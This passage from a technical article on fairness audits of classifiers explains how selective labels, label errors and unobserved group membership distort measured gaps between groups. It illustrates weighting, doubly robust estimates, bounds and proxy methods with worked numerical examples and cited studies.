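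SSME can miss gaps between groups, a weakness that these averages do not show. It fits one pair of clouds to the whole population, so two patients with the same scores get the same probability of being ill, whatever their group. In an earlier example, a score of 0.7 meant a 75 percent chance of being positive in the majority and 50 percent in the minority. If the other classifiers' scores did not reflect this difference, SSME would give everyone with that score about 70 percent and miss a disparity that the audit was meant to find. Fitting separate clouds for each group would avoid this, but 20 labels would include only about 4 minority members, and probably just one positive.

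SSME can also be misled by mistakes that all the classifiers share. If every classifier gives low scores to the same ill minority patients, their scores fall in the middle of the healthy patients' scores. SSME would then count nearly all of them as healthy, much as in the circular audit, unless trusted labels identified them as ill. In prediction-powered inference, the same mistakes would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it, because the trusted labels correct the average directly.

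## When labels are missing for a reason, or wrong

Most of the methods in the previous section assume that labels are missing completely at random and that the trusted labels are correct. If either assumption fails, an audit can show a gap between groups where none exists, or miss a real one. Collecting more labels in the same way won't fix this error.

### Three kinds of missing labels

Labels are missing completely at random if, for example, an investigator chooses whom to label uniformly at random, as Gao and Gronsbell note.

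Labels are "missing at random" when labelling depends on recorded information but on nothing else related to the true class. For example, a hospital might test a fifth of its patients over 60 and a twentieth of the younger ones, choosing randomly within each age band.

Labels are missing not at random when labelling depends on the true class even among people with identical records. A doctor may order a test because a patient looks pale. If nobody records the paleness, tested patients will be ill more often than untested patients with the same records.

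In lending and bail, earlier decisions determine who has a label. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it approves the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this situation its name. Judges see things in court that no database contains, so these labels are probably missing not at random. Auditors often treat the approved or released people as the whole population. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that this can be highly misleading, particularly for fairness measures.

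Why labels are missing also affects the model. Pfohl and colleagues analysed the best possible model learned from selected data, with each person's group as an input. If selection depended only on features or group, the model's probabilities are correct for the whole population. If it depended only on the true class, the probabilities are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in every group. If it depended on the true class together with features or group, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups.

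### A gap created by the labelling rule

Suppose the classifier in the running example finds 90 percent of the positives in both groups. The hospital tests a random tenth of the majority. In the minority, it tests a random 20 percent of the people the classifier marked positive and a random 5 percent of those the classifier marked negative.

| Minority positives | Total | Tested | Weight | Tested × weight |
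|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the classifier | 720 | 144 | 5 | 720 |
| Missed by the classifier | 80 | 4 | 20 | 80 |

Among tested people, the true positive rate is 144/148, or 97 percent, in the minority and 90 percent in the majority. The audit shows a 7-point gap in the minority's favour, although there is none. Even if the classifier missed twice as many minority positives, the measured rate would be 94 percent, so the classifier would still seem to work better for the minority.

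### Weighting and doubly robust estimates

Inverse probability weighting corrects this with the same kind of weights as importance sampling, so a labelled person who had a 5 percent chance of getting a label counts as 20 people. The weighted counts in the last column of the table match the true numbers, and the estimated rate is 720/800, or 90 percent. The correction makes the estimate less stable, because it now depends heavily on about four tested people whom the model missed. If the hospital had happened to test two such people, the estimate would be 95 percent, and if it had tested six, the estimate would be 86 percent.

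Weighting requires that labelling depend only on recorded information and that everyone have some chance of being labelled. If a bank never lends to people below a certain income, no weighting of its borrowers can represent those people. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail on selective labels even if the data includes every relevant factor. They propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing labels. That may help with training, but an audit that treated the experts' decisions as the truth could not detect the experts' biases.

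Auditors rarely know the labelling probabilities and usually have to estimate them from past decisions. Doubly robust estimation adds some protection against getting them wrong, by combining the weights with a model that predicts the true class. The estimated number of positives in a set of people is

Σ [ mᵢ + (Lᵢ / πᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

where mᵢ is the predicted probability that person i is positive, πᵢ is the estimated chance of a label, Lᵢ is 1 for labelled people and 0 for others, and Yᵢ is the true class. It resembles prediction-powered inference, with weights to allow for unequal chances of a label.

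For example, suppose the model gives each of the 2,960 minority members marked negative a 3 percent chance of being ill, or 88.8 positives in total. Among the 148 who were tested, it predicts 4.44 positives and there are 4. The correction is 20 × (4 − 4.44) = −8.8, which lowers the estimate to 80, the true number. If the predictions were right and the weights wrong, the correction would be zero on average, and the estimate would again be 80. The estimate is therefore right if either the weights or the predictions are right.

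*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a related problem, in which earlier decisions change the outcome itself. Its example is a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every tutored pupil passes. Suppose 40 of 100 boys would fail without help, and 20 of those 40 get a tutor. Then 80 boys pass, including 20 whom the model marked as likely to fail. The model's false positive rate therefore appears to be 25 percent for boys and zero for girls, even though it correctly predicted what would happen to every pupil without a tutor.

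Coston and colleagues found a similar effect in more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. Their model predicted the risk that a family would be reported again if nobody investigated the call. Compared with recorded outcomes, the model looked poorly calibrated by race, because investigators had looked into a larger share of the cases involving Black families and reduced those families' risk of being reported again. Under the doubly robust evaluation, the model was well calibrated. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the data contained everything that influenced both the staff's decisions and the outcomes, and nobody can test that assumption with the same data.

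### When the decision maker knew more than the record

Suppose that assumption fails in the hospital example. Doctors again test 148 of the minority members marked negative, but unrecorded symptoms lead them to test 10 of the 80 ill people and 138 of the 2,880 healthy ones. The auditor sees that 5 percent of these people were tested, multiplies the 10 positives by 20, and concludes that the classifier missed 200 ill people. The estimated true positive rate is 720/920, or 78 percent, instead of the true 90 percent. The records would look the same if the classifier really had missed 200 ill people and the doctors had chosen randomly, so no analysis of these records can tell the two cases apart.

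The auditor can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and any stated assumptions. With no assumption about untested people, the true positive rate could be from 5 to 99 percent. A more useful assumption limits how much tested and untested people with the same records can differ. Suppose that, among people marked negative, the untested are at least a third as likely to be ill as the tested, and at most equally likely. The classifier then missed between 73 and 200 ill people. If testing was random among those marked positive, the true positive rate is between 78 and 91 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

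Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed bounds of this kind and applied them to personal loans at a large Australian bank. If unfunded applications were no riskier than funded ones with the same records, a credit model's Brier score was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the others. The ranges for the two groups overlapped only once the researchers allowed unfunded applications to be 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same records. A lender can more easily judge whether a difference that large is plausible than whether any difference exists.

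The same study shows that the choice of measure still matters. The model scored a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter about 60 percent of the time in the higher-income group and 62 percent in the lower-income group, so it ranked applicants almost equally well in both.

If cases are assigned to decision makers roughly at random, an auditor can sometimes get a single estimate instead of a range. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used 595,186 New York cases divided among 268 bail judges, some of whom released more defendants than others. Suppose one judge releases 60 percent of defendants, and 24 percent of those released commit misconduct before trial. Another releases 80 percent, and 28 percent of those released commit misconduct. Extending a straight line through these two points suggests that the misconduct rate would be 32 percent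 if a judge released everyone. This assumes that the line continues beyond the release rates of the most lenient judges.

Arnold and colleagues estimated that an algorithm would recommend release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower, a barely significant difference. Selective labels therefore need not distort an audit much, but the researchers could learn this only by correcting for them.

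The most dependable remedy is to label a small random sample of the people whom the usual process leaves out. If the hospital randomly tested a tenth of the 2,960 minority members marked negative, it would find about 8 of the 80 missed positives. The estimated true positive rate would typically be between 87 and 93 percent, regardless of what the doctors had noticed about other patients. A bank can approve a few random applicants whom it would otherwise reject, and accept some extra defaults. Courts cannot reasonably release dangerous defendants at random. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also complicate it.

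### How wrong labels create a gap

A perfectly random sample can still mislead if its labels are wrong. Suppose two groups each have 20 percent positives, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in both. One group has correct labels. The other has weak labels that mark 10 percent of the true negatives as positive, independently of the classifier. For every 1,000 people in that group:

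| | Marked positive by the classifier | Marked negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Negatives with a positive label | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| All positive labels | 188 | 92 | 280 |

The measured true positive rate is 188/280, or 67 percent, which creates a false gap of 23 points. The measured false positive rate stays at 10 percent, because the classifier marks 72 of the 720 people with negative labels as positive. If the labels instead missed 10 percent of the real positives, the measured true positive rate would stay at 90 percent and the measured false positive rate would rise to 12 percent. False positive labels distort the results more here because negatives are four times as common as positives.

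Label errors can create a gap in measured true positive rates between groups even when they are equally common in each group. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) cites an average label error of 3.4 percent in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. If a random 3.4 percent of labels were wrong in every group, the measured true positive rate would be about 80 percent in a group with 20 percent positives and 71 percent in a group with 10 percent.

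If the labels repeat the classifier's mistakes, they make it look better than it is. If the 80 false labels in the table belonged to the 80 negatives that the classifier wrongly marked positive, its measured true positive rate would be 93 percent and its false positive rate zero. *False Confidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in MRI scans of the neck, where a model trained on expert labels had produced the dataset's automated labels. A new model trained on the same expert labels scored about 8 points higher against the automated labels than against expert ones, on a 100-point scale of overlap. Scores against the automated labels also varied less within each group, which can make a small gap statistically significant and change an audit's result.

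The auditor could correct for known label errors. In the table, 10 percent of true negatives are wrongly labelled positive, and knowing this error rate is enough to recover the true positive rate of 90 percent. But the correction is very sensitive to the error rate. An auditor who believed it was 8 percent would calculate a true positive rate of 84 percent, and one who believed it was 12 percent would calculate 98 percent. Estimating the error rate with a standard error of 2 points takes about 225 true negatives, which requires trusted labels for about 280 people from that group. About 56 of those people would be positives, and they would give a direct estimate of the true positive rate with a standard error of 4 points, compared with about 7 for the correction. Trusted labels are therefore more useful here for measuring the classifier directly than for correcting the weak labels.

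### Experiments on label errors

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly reversed up to 30 percent of the test labels in several datasets without changing the models. The calibration error always changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. In an income prediction task, reversing 10 percent of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20 percent. Errors in the training labels also affected small groups more, and errors in 5 percent of those labels were enough to cause significant changes.

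Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels mainly protected the majority group. In a version of CIFAR-10 with an artificial minority, the majority's calibration held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, while the minority's calibration was sensitive even to low error rates. These experiments probably understate the problem for audits, because Adebayo and colleagues reversed labels at the same rate in every group, whereas real errors may be concentrated in one.

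Language models are an increasingly common source of labels, and recent studies have found little sign that they consistently favour one group of annotators. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compares three language models on four tasks. The models sometimes agreed more with majority groups and sometimes with minority groups. Where the difference was significant, the probability of agreeing with any group was between 0.46 and 0.55.

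*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports similar results on two of three datasets. On the third, the language model's labels differed from 38 percent of the labels from Black annotators and 23 to 30 percent of those from other ethnic groups.

Both studies compared groups of annotators, whereas an audit compares groups of people the labels describe. A language model could agree equally often with Black and White annotators and still wrongly label more comments by Black users as toxic. Knowing the total error rate would not be enough to rule out a problem either, since false positive labels and missed positives affect different measures.

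An auditor can look for suspicious labels without knowing the correct ones, by training a model on the labels and checking where its predictions disagree with them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests this idea by shrinking the outlines in one group's labels. The method identified the group and the direction of the error. It becomes less sensitive if the model also learns the errors, and the paper treats the results as indicators of possible bias, not estimates of its size.

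*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Experts can check by relabelling a random subset from each group, which takes few labels if the problem is large. In the example with the false gap of 23 points, 8 percent of the affected group have a wrong label, so experts who re-examined 63 random members would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one error.

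### When the auditor does not know who belongs to which group

Even when the labels are correct, auditors need to know each person's group. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) notes that US lenders are barred from collecting race or ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Auditors often estimate race from surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. A US regulator used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

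Such estimates use proxies, recorded features related to group membership. One dataset links the proxies to the model's decisions and another, such as a census, links the proxies to race, but neither links race to decisions. Kallus and colleagues prove that the two datasets are generally consistent with many different gaps between groups, unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range of possible gaps.

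Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two areas and approves 800 in the first and 600 in the second. All applicants are Black or White, and the auditor knows only the share of each group in each area.

| | Segregated areas | Mixed areas |
|---|---|---|
| White share in the first and second area | 95% and 5% | 60% and 40% |
| Gap estimated from these shares | 18 points | 4 points |
| Gaps consistent with the data | 10 to 30 points | −60 to 60 points |

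A positive gap means the bank approves White applicants more often. The estimates in the second row treat each applicant in an area as partly White and partly Black, in proportion to the area's shares. This is correct only if approval is unrelated to race within each area, so the method assumes that the discrimination an auditor may be looking for is absent. If the bank approved White applicants 20 points more often than Black ones within each mixed area, the real gap would be 23 points, but the estimate would still be 4 points. Proxies can also exaggerate a gap. Kallus and colleagues cite earlier mortgage studies in which assigning people to a race tended to overestimate the true disparity.

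The bounds in the last row come from counting. In the first mixed area, the bank rejected 200 people, so it must have approved at least 200 of the 400 Black applicants and could have approved all of them. In general, if a share p of an area's applicants belong to a group and the bank approves a share q of all applicants, the share who are both in the group and approved lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). Combining these limits across areas gives the range for the gap. Similar formulas give bounds on gaps in true positive rates, but computing them also requires the true classes.

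Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications in which applicants had stated their race. With county and income as proxies for race, the bounds contained the true gaps but were wide and included zero, so an auditor could not have told which group the lenders favoured.

Better proxies gave clearer results for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. With data on 4,891 patients, the researchers used genetic variants as the proxy because they are related to both ethnicity and the right dose. The bounds showed that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did. They did not show whether it did better for White or Black patients, even when the researchers added the patients' other medicines as a proxy.

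Jung and colleagues found that predicted groups can be useful in training, but in an audit, mistakes in the predictions directly affect the measured gap. If the law allows it, the auditor can instead ask a random sample of people for their group and obtain trusted class labels for the same people. If enough people reply, and no kind of person is more likely to refuse, the auditor can then estimate the gap without predicted groups.
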